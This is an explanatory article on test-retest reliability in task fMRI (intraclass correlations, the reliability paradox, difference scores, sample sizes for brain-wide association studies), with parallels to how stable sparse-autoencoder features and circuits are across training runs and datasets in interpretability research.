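# Test-retest reliability in fMRI and the stability of interpretability findings across training runs

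## What do fMRI and interpretability measure, and what is reliability?

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records brain activity from outside the skull. Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research in which researchers look for the parts of a trained neural network that produce its behaviour. The two fields share few methods, but they share a difficulty. A researcher measures something inside a very complicated system and labels the result, for example as a strong threat response in a person's amygdala or a language model's feature for legal language, but someone who repeats the measurement can get a different answer.

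Psychologists had terms for this difficulty long before either field existed. The main one is test-retest reliability, which is how consistently a measure ranks the same people or items when it is repeated. Brain-imaging researchers have applied the idea to their measures for years. It is newer in interpretability, and Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that researchers seldom report how uncertain or stable their results are.

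### What task fMRI records

An fMRI scanner picks up the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal, which follows the changes in blood oxygenation that accompany neural activity. The scanner does not detect the firing of nerve cells itself. Each image is a grid of small cubes (voxels), each with its own signal over time.

In task fMRI, a person performs a task in the scanner, and researchers usually measure a contrast, which is the signal during the condition of interest minus the signal during a control condition. The subtraction is meant to remove whatever the two conditions have in common, such as looking at a screen and pressing a button. Elliott, Knodt and colleagues (2020) give two standard examples in *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?* The amygdala responds more when people look at emotional faces than when they look at geometric shapes,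 and the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, responds more when people win money than when they lose it.

Researchers need a statistical model to turn the raw fMRI signal into one number per person. *Model Specification and the Reliability of fMRI Results* (Fournier, Chase and colleagues, 2014) describes a common procedure. For each person, the software fits a separate model in every voxel, using the timing of the conditions to predict the rise and fall of the signal. The fitted weights, or the differences between them, then go into a second analysis across people. Researchers who want a single score often average over all the voxels in a region. A person's "amygdala reactivity" is therefore an estimate that depends on several analytic choices.

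Researchers first used these scores mainly to study the group effect, which is the contrast averaged over everyone in the sample. It can show, for example, whether the amygdala generally responds more to faces than to shapes. Later they used the same tasks to test whether people with a larger response are also more anxious, say, or more likely to become depressed. They reasoned that if a region responds to threat, people whose region responds more should be more sensitive to threat. This only works if the differences between people are large, and lasting enough to show up again at the next scan. The group effect can be strong even when those differences are small or don't last.

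Part of the trouble is that "reliable" has two meanings. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, point out that experimenters call an effect reliable when it nearly always replicates, while researchers who study individual differences call a measure reliable when it ranks people consistently. A task can have very high reliability in one sense and low reliability in the other.

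### The intraclass correlation

The usual yardstick for consistent ranking is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the total variance in a measure that is due to lasting differences between people:

ICC = between-person variance ÷ (between-person variance + error variance)

Error here is anything that changes one person's score from session to session for reasons specific to that person and that day, such as scanner noise, head movement or a bad night's sleep. An ICC of 0 means pure noise, and an ICC of 1 means perfect repeatability. If the variance between people is 4 and the error variance is 6, the total variance is 10 and the ICC is 4/10, or 0.40. In that case, 60% of the variance in people's scores on any one day is temporary.

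Researchers can't observe the two variances directly, so they scan a sample twice and compute a mean square between people (BMS) and a mean square for error (EMS). For two sessions, the ICC that Elliott and colleagues use is (BMS − EMS) ÷ (BMS + EMS). With the variances above, BMS would on average be 2 × 4 + 6 = 14 and EMS would be 6, so the ICC is 8 ÷ 20, or 0.40 again. In a real sample the estimate can fall below zero, which researchers interpret as no stability.

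This version is called ICC(3,1), and it ignores any shift that everyone shares. If every amygdala responds a little more weakly at the second session because the faces are no longer new, ICC(3,1) does not change. A stricter version, ICC(2,1), adds the variance between sessions to the denominator, so a shared shift lowers it. In the example, a session variance of 2 would reduce the ICC to 4 ÷ 12, or 0.33. McDermott, Kirlic and colleagues (2021), in *Test–retest reliability of approach‐avoidance conflict decision‐making during functional magnetic resonance imaging*, recommend ICC(3,1) wherever practice or habituation is likely.

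The ICC depends on more than rank order. Demidenko, Mumford and Poldrack (2024), in *Impact of analytic decisions on test–retest reliability of individual and group estimates*, give the example of five scores (1, 3, 6, 9 and 12) that triple at the second measurement. The order stays the same and the ordinary correlation is 1.0, but the ICC(3,1) is only .60 because the distances between people have changed.

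McDermott and colleagues cite bands that rate an ICC under 0.4 as poor, 0.4 to 0.59 as fair, 0.6 to 0.74 as good, and 0.75 and above as excellent. Elliott and colleagues add a stricter standard of 0.8 for clinical use. These are conventions, and Fournier and colleagues note that they come from a different research context and that fMRI has no agreed minimum. A measure at 0.41 is not meaningfully better than one at 0.39. Still, the bands help interpret the average ICC of 0.397 that Elliott and colleagues found across 90 task-fMRI experiments.

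### How a dependable effect can rank people badly

The ICC depends on the people measured as well as the instrument. In the made-up figures below, 25 people have an average activation of 5 units and the error variance stays at 6, while the true variation between people changes. The last column gives the t-statistic for the group effect, calculated by dividing the average by its standard error. A larger t means stronger evidence that the average is not zero.

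| Variance between people | Error variance | ICC | t for the group effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.14 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.40 | 7.9 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.75 | 5.1 |

The measurement is equally noisy in every row. As people become more alike, the group effect gets easier to detect and the ranking gets worse. The arithmetic behind this is simple, as Hedge and colleagues explain: the variance between people is the numerator of the ICC, but it sits in the denominator of the t-test. Experimenters have good reason to prefer tasks on which everybody shows about the same effect, and those are poor tasks for telling people apart. (Noise is bad for both purposes, so a cleaner measurement always helps.)

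Hedge and colleagues checked this on seven classic behavioural tasks, which students completed twice, three weeks apart. *The reliability paradox* reports reliabilities from 0 to .82, most of them low for such commonly used tasks. They were low mainly because the students differed little from one another, not because the measurements were especially noisy. One of the seven was the Stroop task, in which people are slower to name the ink colour of a word when the word spells a different colour. Every attempt in one large replication project reproduced the Stroop effect. Yet Elliott and colleagues, citing Hedge and colleagues' data, put the task's mean ICC at .45.

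It is less clear whether brain activity follows the same pattern. Demidenko and colleagues note that few empirical studies have examined whether low ICCs in fMRI come from too little variation between people, too much variation within them, or both.

Here, "group effect" means the average response within a group, which can be measured reliably even when the ranking of individuals is poor. The term does not cover differences between groups, such as patients and healthy controls. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* (Karvelis and Diaconescu, 2025) collects several published claims that low reliability does no harm to such comparisons, and shows that they are mistaken. A difference between patients and controls is a difference between people, so noise shrinks it just as it shrinks a correlation.

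### What low reliability does to a correlation

Most researchers who rank people by a brain measure want to correlate the ranking with something else, such as an anxiety score. Unreliability in either measure pulls that correlation towards zero, by an amount that classical test theory makes exact:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Each observed score is a true score plus random error. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, they add nothing to the covariance between A and B, but they increase the spread of each. A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two spreads, so it shrinks.

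Suppose the true correlation between brain activity and a trait is 0.30, the brain measure has a reliability of 0.40, and the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80. The square root of 0.40 × 0.80 is about 0.57, so the researcher should expect to observe a correlation of about 0.30 × 0.57, or 0.17. The variance explained falls from 9% to a little under 3%. Even if brain activity and the trait were perfectly correlated, these two instruments would show a correlation of about 0.57. The formula gives the correlation expected in a very large sample, and the correlation in a small sample can be well above or below it.

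Karvelis and Diaconescu derive that, when two groups are compared and group membership is known without error, the observed standardised difference equals the true difference times the square root of the ICC. With an ICC of 0.40, a true difference of 0.50 standard deviations is observed as about 0.32.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

Interpretability researchers can read every number in a network directly, so they don't need a scanner. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number in the list seldom has a clear meaning on its own, so researchers look for directions, which are combinations of the numbers that might stand for something a person would recognise.

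A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that searches for such directions automatically. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, set out the standard form. An encoder takes the activations, *h*, multiplies them by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset and applies a sparsity rule. The result, *z*, is a list with one entry for each feature the SAE has, and most of the entries are zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations from the few features that remain:

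*z* = σ(W_enc *h* + b_enc)

*ĥ* = W_dec *z* + b_dec

Here σ is the sparsity rule and *ĥ* is the reconstruction. Each column of the decoder matrix is a direction in activation space. Researchers call this direction, together with the encoder's rule for when it is active, a feature. The number of features is the dictionary size. In their main experiments, Gerasimov and colleagues use 16,384 features and let 64 of them (about 0.4%) be active on any one token.

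Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, the squared distance between *h* and *ĥ* plus, in some designs, a penalty for using too many features. The two designs most relevant here differ in how they keep *z* sparse. The older one passes the encoder's output through a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and adds an L1 penalty to the loss, the sum of the activations multiplied by a constant that the researcher picks. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero, so it doesn't need this penalty.

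If the encoder outputs 2.1, −0.4, 0.3 and 1.2 for four features, ReLU leaves three of them active, with an L1 sum of 3.6. Training then pushes that sum down wherever this does little harm to reconstruction. The weak 0.3 may well disappear, but the penalty also makes the 2.1 and the 1.2 somewhat smaller than they would be in the best reconstruction. TopK with *k* set to 2 keeps the 2.1 and the 1.2 and drops the others immediately. It fixes the number of active features in advance, whereas under ReLU with L1 that number varies from token to token.

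After training, a researcher or another language model names a feature by reading the passages on which it is active and writing a short description. The loss has no term for whether a feature makes sense to a reader or would appear again if training were repeated.

### What a circuit is, and how researchers find one

SAE features are candidates for what a model represents, while circuits concern how it computes. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers say produces a particular behaviour. They find circuits by intervening, which means changing something inside the network and seeing what happens to the output.

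One of the behaviours that Méloux and colleagues study is subject-verb agreement. To take a made-up case, the clean input might be "The keys on the table", after which the model should prefer "are" to "is". The corrupted input is the same phrase with "key". The researcher gives the model the clean input and notes how strongly it prefers "are"; say the score is 3.0. Next she gives it the clean input again, but replaces the value of one component with the value it takes on the corrupted input. If the preference drops to 1.0, that component carried a good deal of the information about number. If it drops only to 2.9, the component hardly matters here. The change in the output is the component's importance score for this pair of inputs. (Many studies go the other way, and restore a clean value inside a corrupted computation.)

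A score from one pair of sentences applies only to that pair. To draw conclusions about agreement in general, researchers average the scores over a dataset of pairs, then use a selection rule, in the simplest case a threshold, to turn the averages into a circuit. Computing the scores exactly takes two passes through the model for every connection and every input, so most work on larger models uses a faster approximation that estimates each score from gradients, which measure how the output would respond to very small changes.

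When a connection's average score is near the threshold, a small change in the score can add the connection to the circuit or remove it. Méloux and colleagues compare the circuits from two attempts using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 50 have an overlap of 50 ÷ 150, or 0.33. Interpreting this figure requires care because circuits that include a larger share of the model's connections overlap more by chance. Two random selections of half the connections would also overlap by about 0.33, while two random selections of a tenth would overlap by about 0.05.

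Brain researchers also use Jaccard overlap, though for group effects. Demidenko and colleagues compute ICCs for individual people and use Jaccard overlap to check whether the group-average map passes a threshold in the same voxels at both sessions. A circuit averaged over a dataset is more like that group map than a ranking of people, so it would be wrong to use the ICC bands to interpret a Jaccard overlap of 0.4.

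### Four things a researcher can repeat

Researchers repeat an fMRI measurement by scanning the same person again, and that person will have changed a little since the first scan. A trained language model does not change between measurements, so the same text produces the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences, and the same analysis with the same settings gives the same answer. Repeating a measurement on a model is informative only if the researcher deliberately varies something, and there are four main things to vary.

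One option is to repeat only the SAE run. The researcher keeps the language model and its activations fixed and trains a new SAE from a different seed, the number that sets its random starting weights. This tests the tool by checking whether a feature depends on those starting weights. A new SAE lists its features in an arbitrary order, so the researcher has to match them up before comparing. Gerasimov and colleagues count a feature as found again if some feature in the other SAE points in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). They train 96 SAEs that differ only in their seeds and, for each feature in one of them, calculate the fraction of the other 95 that contain a match. This fraction is the feature's reappearance rate. The test is necessary because earlier work had already shown that changing the seed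 alone can produce a substantially different set of features. Changing the dictionary size as well is a further test, because the second SAE then has more or fewer features to divide the same activations among.

A natural way to test a circuit's reliability is to check whether another set of example sentences, or another defensible way of scoring them, leads to the same circuit. Méloux and colleagues test the effects of sampling and analysis settings separately. To study sampling, they draw 100 new datasets from the original one, with replacement, and repeat the whole search on each. To study settings, they hold the data fixed and change choices such as whether to combine the scores by their mean or their median. Separating the two is useful because a larger dataset can reduce the instability that comes from sampling but will not settle which settings are right.

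Neither of these shows whether a finding holds in other models. Testing that requires a new model run, which means training the language model itself again from another seed. Comparing the runs can reveal whether a feature or circuit is specific to one network or comes from the recipe of architecture, data and training. Failure to find it again has a different meaning here, because the two networks may do the same job in different ways and both descriptions could be correct.

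Researchers can also compare checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during a single training run, to see when a feature or circuit appears and whether it lasts. A difference between two checkpoints may be measurement error or something the model learned in between, and telling the two apart requires knowing how much the method's results vary on a single checkpoint. fMRI researchers face a similar problem whenever they scan someone before and after treatment. Fournier and colleagues point out that unless researchers also scan people more than once before treatment begins, they may have no way of knowing how much the measure changes without treatment.

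## How reliable are task-fMRI measures of individual differences?

Before 2020 most of the evidence came from small studies, some of which reached opposite conclusions about the same task. Elliott and colleagues set out to combine them. They searched Google Scholar for English-language articles, published up to April 2019, that had measured activation in brain regions more than once with the same task and scanner. They kept 56 articles, which reported 1,146 ICCs from 66 tasks, and grouped the ICCs into 90 experiments. Each experiment was one sample doing one task over one retest interval. (The paper's abstract gives 1,008 participants in total and its results section gives 1,088.)

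### The meta-analysis

The average ICC of 0.397 comes from the 77 of 90 experiments for which every calculated ICC was reported. It is close to the cutoff between poor and fair, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.33 to 0.46. Of the individual values, 56% were poor, 24% fair and 20% good or excellent.

In the other 13 experiments, researchers calculated many ICCs but published only those that passed a cut-off, such as statistical significance. The published ICCs average 0.705. Elliott and colleagues analysed these experiments separately because this selection inflates the average, and the gap between the averages for the two sets of experiments suggests that the inflation is large. Someone who read only these 13 would think that task fMRI ranks people well.

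An earlier review, Bennett and Miller's *How reliable are the results from functional magnetic resonance imaging?* (2010), found higher reliability. It covered 13 studies with ICCs from 0.16 to 0.88 and a mean of 0.50, according to Buimer, Pas and colleagues (2020) in *The YOUth cohort study*. One likely reason for the higher figure is the choice of tasks. *Neural responses to children's faces*, which itself found mostly low ICCs, points out that some of the reviewed experiments measured very basic processes such as movement. Selective reporting may also have raised the figure.

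Reliability is also a problem when researchers scan people at rest. These studies often correlate the signals from pairs of brain regions to get a score for each connection. Noble and colleagues pooled 25 such studies in 2019, and Buimer and colleagues report the mean ICC from that analysis as 0.29 per connection. However, a single connection is a very narrow measure, and Elliott and colleagues cite evidence that connectivity becomes highly reliable when the scans are long.

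Elliott and colleagues looked for features of the experiments that might explain why some ICCs were higher. Regions in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, had clearly higher ICCs than regions deep inside it, which is a problem for research on the amygdala and the ventral striatum. They found no evidence that the type of task, its length or the time between scans affected the ICC. These null results are weak evidence of no effect, because the median experiment had only 17 participants. By the usual approximation, an ICC of 0.40 in 17 people has a 95% interval from about −0.1 to a little over 0.7. Longer and shorter tasks also differed in many other ways, so comparing them across studies is a poor test of whether lengthening a given task would help.

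### The new scans

An average over two decades of studies could hide a few reliable tasks, or reflect old scanners and inconsistent processing. Elliott and colleagues therefore analysed two recent datasets, and posted their plan before they began. One came from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans, and included 45 adults scanned twice on seven tasks, about 140 days apart. The other came from the Dunedin Study, which has followed people born in one New Zealand city in 1972 and 1973, and included 20 members scanned twice on four tasks, about 79 days apart. For each task, they averaged the signal over the region that the task is designed to activate.

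The 11 ICCs ranged from 0.067 to 0.485. The mean was 0.251 in the Human Connectome Project and 0.309 in the Dunedin Study. Among the seven Human Connectome Project tasks, only the language task had reliability above the poor range, at 0.485. None of the four Dunedin tasks reached 0.6, the threshold for good reliability.

Every task produced the expected activation when the researchers averaged over the group, so nothing was obviously wrong with the tasks. Analysing the left and right sides of the brain separately did not improve reliability. Replacing the whole anatomical region with a small sphere around the group's peak activation raised mean reliability to 0.381 in the Human Connectome Project data and hardly changed it in the Dunedin data. More surprisingly, activation in the regions that a task targets ranked people no more reliably than activation in regions chosen for other tasks,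 though the samples were small.

Anatomical measurements of the same people in the same scanners were very repeatable. Average cortical thickness had ICCs of 0.953 and 0.939 in the two datasets, and total cortical surface area had ICCs above 0.99 in both. Gross errors such as mixed-up records or badly aligned images would have lowered these figures too.

People can change over two to five months, so some of what the ICC counts as error could be real change. Scanning people twice on the same day is a way to check. *Unreliability of putative fMRI biomarkers during emotional face processing* (Nord, Gray and colleagues, 2017) found poor reliability in most comparisons for the amygdala and the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, a region often studied in depression research, even between two runs on the same day. The fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces, had good to excellent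 reliability between days in every task. Slow changes in the participants can't explain the poor same-day reliability, and neither can a generally noisy scanner, since the fusiform data came from the same scans.

Small samples can't explain the low figures either. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study scans thousands of American children on tasks involving reward, response inhibition and working memory. In *Reliability and stability challenges in ABCD task fMRI data* (2022), Kennedy and colleagues estimated reliability in the regions that these tasks usually activate. It averaged about 0.09 within a session and about 0.07 between sessions two years apart. Children's development over those two years is not the main problem, because reliability was almost as low within a session. Head movement is part of the problem. In the quarter of children who moved least, reliability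 was about 2.5 times as high as in the quarter who moved most, but still poor.

McDermott and colleagues found higher reliability for regional activation. They scanned 30 adults twice, about 17 days apart, on a task in which people had to accept a risk of unpleasant pictures and sounds to earn a few cents. During the unpleasant outcomes, the ICC was 0.69 in the striatum, 0.63 in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and 0.60 in the amygdala. These are good values for single regions, but they come from one small sample and from the more reliable combinations of region and task phase, so they need repeating before anyone relies on them.

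### Why the maps are better than the rankings

Elliott and colleagues attribute the low reliability estimates to the tasks, which experimenters designed to show how the average brain responds while keeping differences between people small. If they are right, this is the same reliability paradox that Hedge and colleagues found in behavioural tasks.

In *Test-retest reliability of task-based and resting-state blood oxygen level dependence*, Holiga, Sambataro and colleagues (2018) scanned 30 healthy volunteers twice, 14 days apart, on eight common tasks. Their data let us compare the reliability of group maps and individual rankings in the same people. For each task, they first mapped the group's average activation at each visit and checked whether the same voxels were high and low both times. The ICC for this comparison measures how consistently voxels rank, after averaging across people. It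 was good for one task and excellent for the other seven.

They then checked at each voxel whether the same people showed higher and lower activation at both visits. In activated regions, the results ranged from poor to good, depending on the task. In a working-memory task, the group map had an ICC of 0.97, but the median voxel's ICC for differences between people was only 0.44. In a task where people try to win money, the group map's ICC was slightly lower, at 0.93, but the median voxel's was higher, at 0.59.

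Averaging over all the activated voxels gave one score per person. The ICC of this score was 0.88 for the money task and −0.21 for the working-memory task, although the second figure is extremely uncertain with 30 people. The 0.88 is the reliability of a score averaged over both visits, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures from Elliott and colleagues. The equivalent for a single visit is about 0.79, which is still high.

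Holiga and colleagues found that tasks with more widespread activation (or deactivation) had higher reliability in those regions, with a correlation of 0.65. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the paradox, in which tasks differ only in how alike people are, so a stronger group effect should go with a worse ranking of individuals. But tasks also differ in how noisy their measurements are, and a cleaner signal improves both the group map and the ranking. The correlation rests on only eight tasks, but it suggests that noise accounts for a good part of the difference between tasks.

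### What subtraction costs

Most task-fMRI scores are differences between two conditions, and subtraction can turn two reliable measurements into an unreliable one.

Suppose that people's scores have a variance of 10 in each condition, of which 8 comes from lasting differences between people and 2 is error. Each condition then has a reliability of 0.80. Suppose also that the two conditions correlate at 0.70, because people who respond strongly to faces tend to respond strongly to shapes too. The covariance is therefore 7, and if the errors are independent, all of it comes from lasting differences.

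Subtracting one condition from the other removes what they share. The lasting variance in the difference is 8 + 8 − (2 × 7) = 2. The errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to 4. The difference score therefore has a reliability of 2 ÷ (2 + 4), or 0.33.

When the two conditions have equal variances, the general formula is:

reliability of the difference = (average reliability of the conditions − their correlation) ÷ (1 − their correlation)

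The difference would have a reliability of 0.60 if the correlation were 0.50, but only 0.20 if it were 0.75. A good control condition resembles the condition of interest in every respect except one. The closer the resemblance, the higher the correlation is likely to be, and the less reliable the difference.

The same loss appears in real scans. *Reliability of the fMRI-based assessment of self-evaluation in individuals with internet gaming disorder* examined a task in which people evaluate themselves and others, with scans a year apart. The separate conditions had good reliability in some regions, but the contrast between judging oneself and judging others had poor reliability. The paper suggests that researchers might use one condition alone where the two conditions are closely correlated.

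Measuring the response to faces without a control condition would raise the ICC, but it would also change what the score means. The score would include the response to seeing anything at all, and perhaps how strongly the person's blood vessels react to neural activity. Both could be very stable and have nothing to do with emotion. Fennema, O'Daly and colleagues had a similar problem in *Internal reliability of blame-related functional MRI measures in major depressive disorder*. Their simpler measures were more consistent than their complex ones, but the simple measures of connectivity between regions did not predict which patients were at risk of another episode of depression, which was the reason for wanting such a measure.

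### How far more data can help

If the error is random, averaging over more data should reduce it. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability to expect from *k* times as much data:

new reliability = *k* × old reliability ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × old reliability)

The ICC is the share of total variance that comes from lasting differences between people. Averaging *k* equivalent measurements leaves those differences unchanged and divides the error variance by *k*, which raises the ICC. With a between-person variance of 4 and an error variance of 6, the ICC is 0.40. Six times the data reduces the error variance to 1 and raises the ICC to 4 ÷ 5, or 0.80. Raising a ten-minute task from the task-fMRI average of 0.40 to the usual clinical standard of 0.80 would therefore take an hour of scanning. A task that starts at 0.25, about the Human Connectome Project average, would need 12 times the data,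 or two hours.

The formula assumes that each new measurement has independent error, which may not be true of extra minutes in the same session. If someone slept badly, that will affect the whole session however long it lasts. In the example, suppose that 2 of the 6 units of error variance come from differences between days and the other 4 from noise within the session. Extra scanning on the same day reduces only the 4 units of within-session noise.

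| Amount of data | ICC if the extra scanning is on separate days | ICC if it is all on the same day |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2× | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 4× | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| 6× | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 12× | 0.89 | 0.63 |

In this example, the ICC from a single day could never exceed 0.67. The split between the two kinds of error is invented, and researchers would need repeated sessions to estimate it for a real task. Six short sessions can give a much more reliable measure than one long one, although they are harder to arrange.

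Precision imaging takes this approach much further by scanning a few people for many hours. In *Precision Functional Mapping of Individual Human Brains* (2017), Gordon and colleagues collected about five hours of resting scans and six hours of task scans from each of ten adults. Long scans have given reliable measures of connectivity, but Elliott and colleagues describe the evidence for task measures as preliminary. They also warn that long scans are hard on children and patients, who move more as a scan goes on. Showing films might help, since people seem to stay still for longer while watching them.

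Hierarchical statistical models are a cheaper option. The usual method averages each person's trials into one score and calculates an ICC from those scores, so trial-to-trial noise counts as unreliability. A hierarchical model uses the individual trials to estimate how much responses vary between trials, between days and between people. It can then estimate what the reliability would be with unlimited trials. In the example above, a model that correctly separated the trial noise would give a reliability of 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67, for one day of scanning.

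This is useful for finding out whether a task is hopeless or merely too short. It is much less useful for scoring a particular person. The model improves noisy scores by pulling them towards the group average, but if everyone has the same number of trials and the same amount of noise, it pulls all the scores by the same proportion and the ranking doesn't change. Elliott and colleagues recommend exploring models that estimate a common factor behind several measures, but these have a similar limit, because they help only to the extent that the extra measures add information.

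### Patterns across the whole brain

Averaging a region is a crude way to summarise a scan because it gives every voxel in the region the same weight and ignores the rest of the brain. *Functional MRI Can Be Highly Reliable* (Kragel, Han and colleagues, 2021), a reply to Elliott and colleagues, argues that the low reliability figures are due more to this kind of measure than to fMRI itself. It reports same-day reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.73 for multivariate patterns, which combine activity from many voxels, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for single regions.

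The best-documented pattern is the Neurologic Pain Signature. Its developers applied heat at several intensities to healthy volunteers and used machine learning to find a weight for each voxel, so that the weighted sum of activity predicted how much pain the volunteers reported. To score a new person, a researcher multiplies the activity in each voxel by its original weight and adds up the results. Because the sum includes so many voxels, much of the noise specific to one place averages out.

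Han, Ashar and colleagues (2022), in *Effect sizes and test-retest reliability of the fMRI-based neurologic pain signature*, tested the signature on data not used to develop it. In 295 people from eight studies, the ICC within a single day was 0.84, with an average of about 70 painful stimuli per person. Excellent reliability required at least 60 trials. In two further studies with longer intervals, the ICC was 0.74 over five days (29 people, 30 trials each) and 0.46 over a month (40 people, only 5 trials each).

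Across those three figures, the number of trials falls along with the ICC, so the lower values are no evidence that the signature fades over time. If 70 trials give 0.84, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts about 0.69 for 30 trials and 0.27 for 5, even if the people don't change at all. The observed values are higher than both predictions. This is a rough calculation across small and very different samples (the one-month study applied pressure to the thumbs of people with chronic back pain), so it can't show that the signature is stable over a month.

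In the same-day figures from Kragel and colleagues' reply, anything that stays constant for a day, such as a person's mood or tiredness, counts as a lasting difference between people. Elliott and colleagues had already noted that consistency within a session is not enough for a measure meant to predict someone's future health. For that purpose, researchers need to show that people's ranking holds over the months or years the prediction covers, with enough trials at each scan that noise doesn't hide a stable ranking.

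*fMRI can be highly reliable, but it depends on what you measure*, the preprint of the reply, also argues that some uses of brain imaging don't require ranking people. For example, a company testing a painkiller wants to know whether the drug changes the response within each person. The pain signature looks well suited to this. Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which the signature's response fell substantially when people received the opioid remifentanil, and a meta-analysis in which placebos barely affected it.

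Han and colleagues found that the signature tracked changes in pain within a person very well, with a standardised effect size of 1.45, but was much more weakly related to which people reported more pain than others, at 0.49. They conclude that the signature and the pain reports vary between people for different reasons, and that one cannot substitute for the other. Even a brain measure with an ICC of 0.84 may therefore be a rather weak predictor of the trait a researcher is interested in.

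## Why do brain-wide association studies need thousands of people?

Reliability limits how strongly a brain measure can correlate with a trait, but the actual correlation may be far below that limit, and researchers have to estimate it from the people they managed to scan. Scanning the same people again tests the measure's reliability, while repeating the study on new people also tests whether the original result was due to chance differences in who was sampled.

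A brain-wide association study (BWAS) correlates brain measures with a trait or symptom across many people. Other groups have failed to replicate many of the correlations found in these studies. In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) suspected that the samples were too small, since the median neuroimaging study has only about 25 participants. They tested this on three of the largest datasets available, with about 50,000 people in total.

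### Eleven million correlations

The three datasets were the ABCD Study, the Human Connectome Project and UK Biobank, which covers middle-aged and older adults. The last column of the table gives the reliability of resting connectivity.

| Dataset | People | Age | Resting scan per person | Reliability of connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD Study | 11,874 | 9–10 | 20 minutes | 0.48 |
| Human Connectome Project | 1,200 | 22–35 | 60 minutes | 0.79 |
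| UK Biobank | 35,735 | 40–69 | 6 minutes | 0.39 |

The main analysis used the 3,928 ABCD children who had at least eight minutes of resting data with almost no head movement. Marek and colleagues measured the thickness of each child's cortex and the connectivity between every pair of 394 brain regions (77,421 pairs). They also averaged both measures over larger areas and networks. They then correlated the brain measures with 41 other variables, including cognitive test scores, ratings of psychiatric symptoms, and physical measures such as body mass index.

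The median absolute value of about 11 million correlations was 0.01. The strongest 1% were above 0.06, and the largest that replicated in separate participants was 0.16, which explains less than 3% of the variance. Adjusting for sociodemographic factors such as parental income made the strongest correlations slightly smaller.

The median of 0.01 is not good evidence of even a weak link, because chance alone would produce about the same median in a sample of 3,928 if every true correlation were zero. The cut-off for the top 1% of correlations is more informative. It was 0.06, while chance alone would put it at about 0.04. When Marek and colleagues relaxed the movement rule and kept 9,753 children, the cut-off was still 0.06, although chance would then put it below 0.03. The strongest correlations are therefore small but not just sampling noise, though head movement and family background may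 still contribute to them.

Task scans did not correlate more strongly with behaviour than resting scans did. In the Human Connectome Project data, Marek and colleagues correlated 86 task contrasts with 39 behavioural measures, and the spread of correlations closely matched that for resting connectivity.

### How many people a correlation needs

The usual aim is 80% power, which means that a study has an 80% chance of a significant result if the correlation is real. The calculation below assumes a two-sided test at the 5% level. It starts with Fisher's transformation, which replaces the correlation *r* with

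C = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)]

The advantage of C is that its standard error is about 1 ÷ √(*n* − 3), whatever the true correlation. A result is significant if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of estimates to get that far, the true value has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out, or 2.80 in total. Setting C equal to 2.80 ÷ √(*n* − 3) and solving for *n* gives

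*n* = (2.80 ÷ C)² + 3

For a correlation of 0.30, C is 0.31 and the study needs about 85 people. When *r* is small, C is almost the same as *r*, so halving the correlation roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

| True correlation | People needed for one planned test | People needed when correcting for 77,421 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 85 | 360 |
| 0.17 | 270 | 1,150 |
| 0.10 | 780 | 3,400 |
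| 0.06 | 2,200 | 9,400 |

The middle column applies when a researcher tests one correlation chosen in advance. A whole-brain search runs a separate test for every connection. At the 5% level, 77,421 tests would produce about 3,900 significant results even if no connection were related to the trait.

The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. An estimate then has to be about 4.98 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. The 2.80 in the formula becomes 5.82, which makes the required sample more than four times as large. Marek and colleagues arrived at similar numbers. They needed 2,200 people to detect the top 1% of correlations without correction and 9,500 with it.

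### Why small samples give large correlations

Marek and colleagues drew random samples of several sizes from the ABCD children, 1,000 samples at each size, to see what a typical small study would find. With 25 children per sample, the 99% confidence interval around even the strongest associations was about ±0.52. Two samples of that size could give significant correlations in opposite directions between the same brain network and the same trait.

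Significant results are more likely to reach a journal, and in a small sample only a large correlation can be significant. The errors in published estimates therefore don't average out the way they would if researchers published every estimate. The next table shows the consequences for a true correlation of 0.06, calculated with the formula above for a single test at the 5% level.

| People in the study | Smallest significant correlation | Chance of a significant result | Share of significant results with the wrong sign |
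|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.40 | 6% | 21% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 9% | 6% |
| 500 | 0.09 | 27% | under 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 47% | under 1% |
| 2,200 | 0.04 | 80% | under 1% |

A researcher with 25 participants can get a significant result here only by overestimating the correlation more than sixfold, and about one in five significant results has the wrong sign. Even if every researcher is honest, a literature of small studies that reports only significant findings will consist largely of exaggerated ones.

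The ABCD samples showed the same problems. Marek and colleagues treated a correlation as real if it was significant in the full sample, then counted how often smaller samples missed it. Samples of 1,000 children still missed 75% to 100% of these correlations, depending on the significance threshold. Half of the correlations that were significant in samples of that size were at least double their full-sample value.

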